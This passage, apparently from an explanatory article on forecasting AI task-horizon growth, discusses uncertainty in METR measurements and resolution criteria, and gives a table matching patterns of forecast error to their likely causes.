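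The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or about two and a half years of growth at the long-run rate. No growth model can remove that uncertainty. A forecaster has to say in advance how to count such runs, which version of the task suite applies, and what happens if METR publishes no number. According to Metavert, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so the suite may never give a reliable outcome for a forecast of 40 or 100 hours.

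### Warning signs of a bad forecast

Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and call for systematic checks of influential models against outcomes. A forecaster who keeps a dated record of forecasts can often identify a specific fault from the pattern of errors, well before there are enough outcomes to measure coverage precisely.

| Warning sign | Likely fault |
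|---|---|
| Several separate outcomes in a row fall on the same side of the median | The growth rate is out of date |
| Outcomes miss on both sides, even a few months ahead | The yearly shocks are too small |
| Coverage is good at six months and poor at two years | The model treats the growth rate as known, or leaves out rate changes |
| The error is large at once and then stays about the same | The starting value is wrong or out of date, or the measurement has changed |
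| Almost every outcome falls inside the interval, but the score is worse than the baseline's | The interval is too wide |
| A covariate helps only when the hindcast uses its later recorded values | The forecaster can't predict the covariate |
| Moving the start of the fitting window by a year changes the forecast severalfold | The data don't determine the growth rate |
| Each revision moves the forecast in the same direction | The forecaster reacts too little to new evidence |
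| People who agree on the facts disagree about whether the forecast was right | The forecast never defined its outcome clearly |

Each pattern can also arise by chance. If the median is right and the outcomes are independent, five in a row will fall on the same side of it one time in 16. Such a run is a reason to check the growth rate, but not to replace it without other evidence, such as a new training method or a sudden change in spending.
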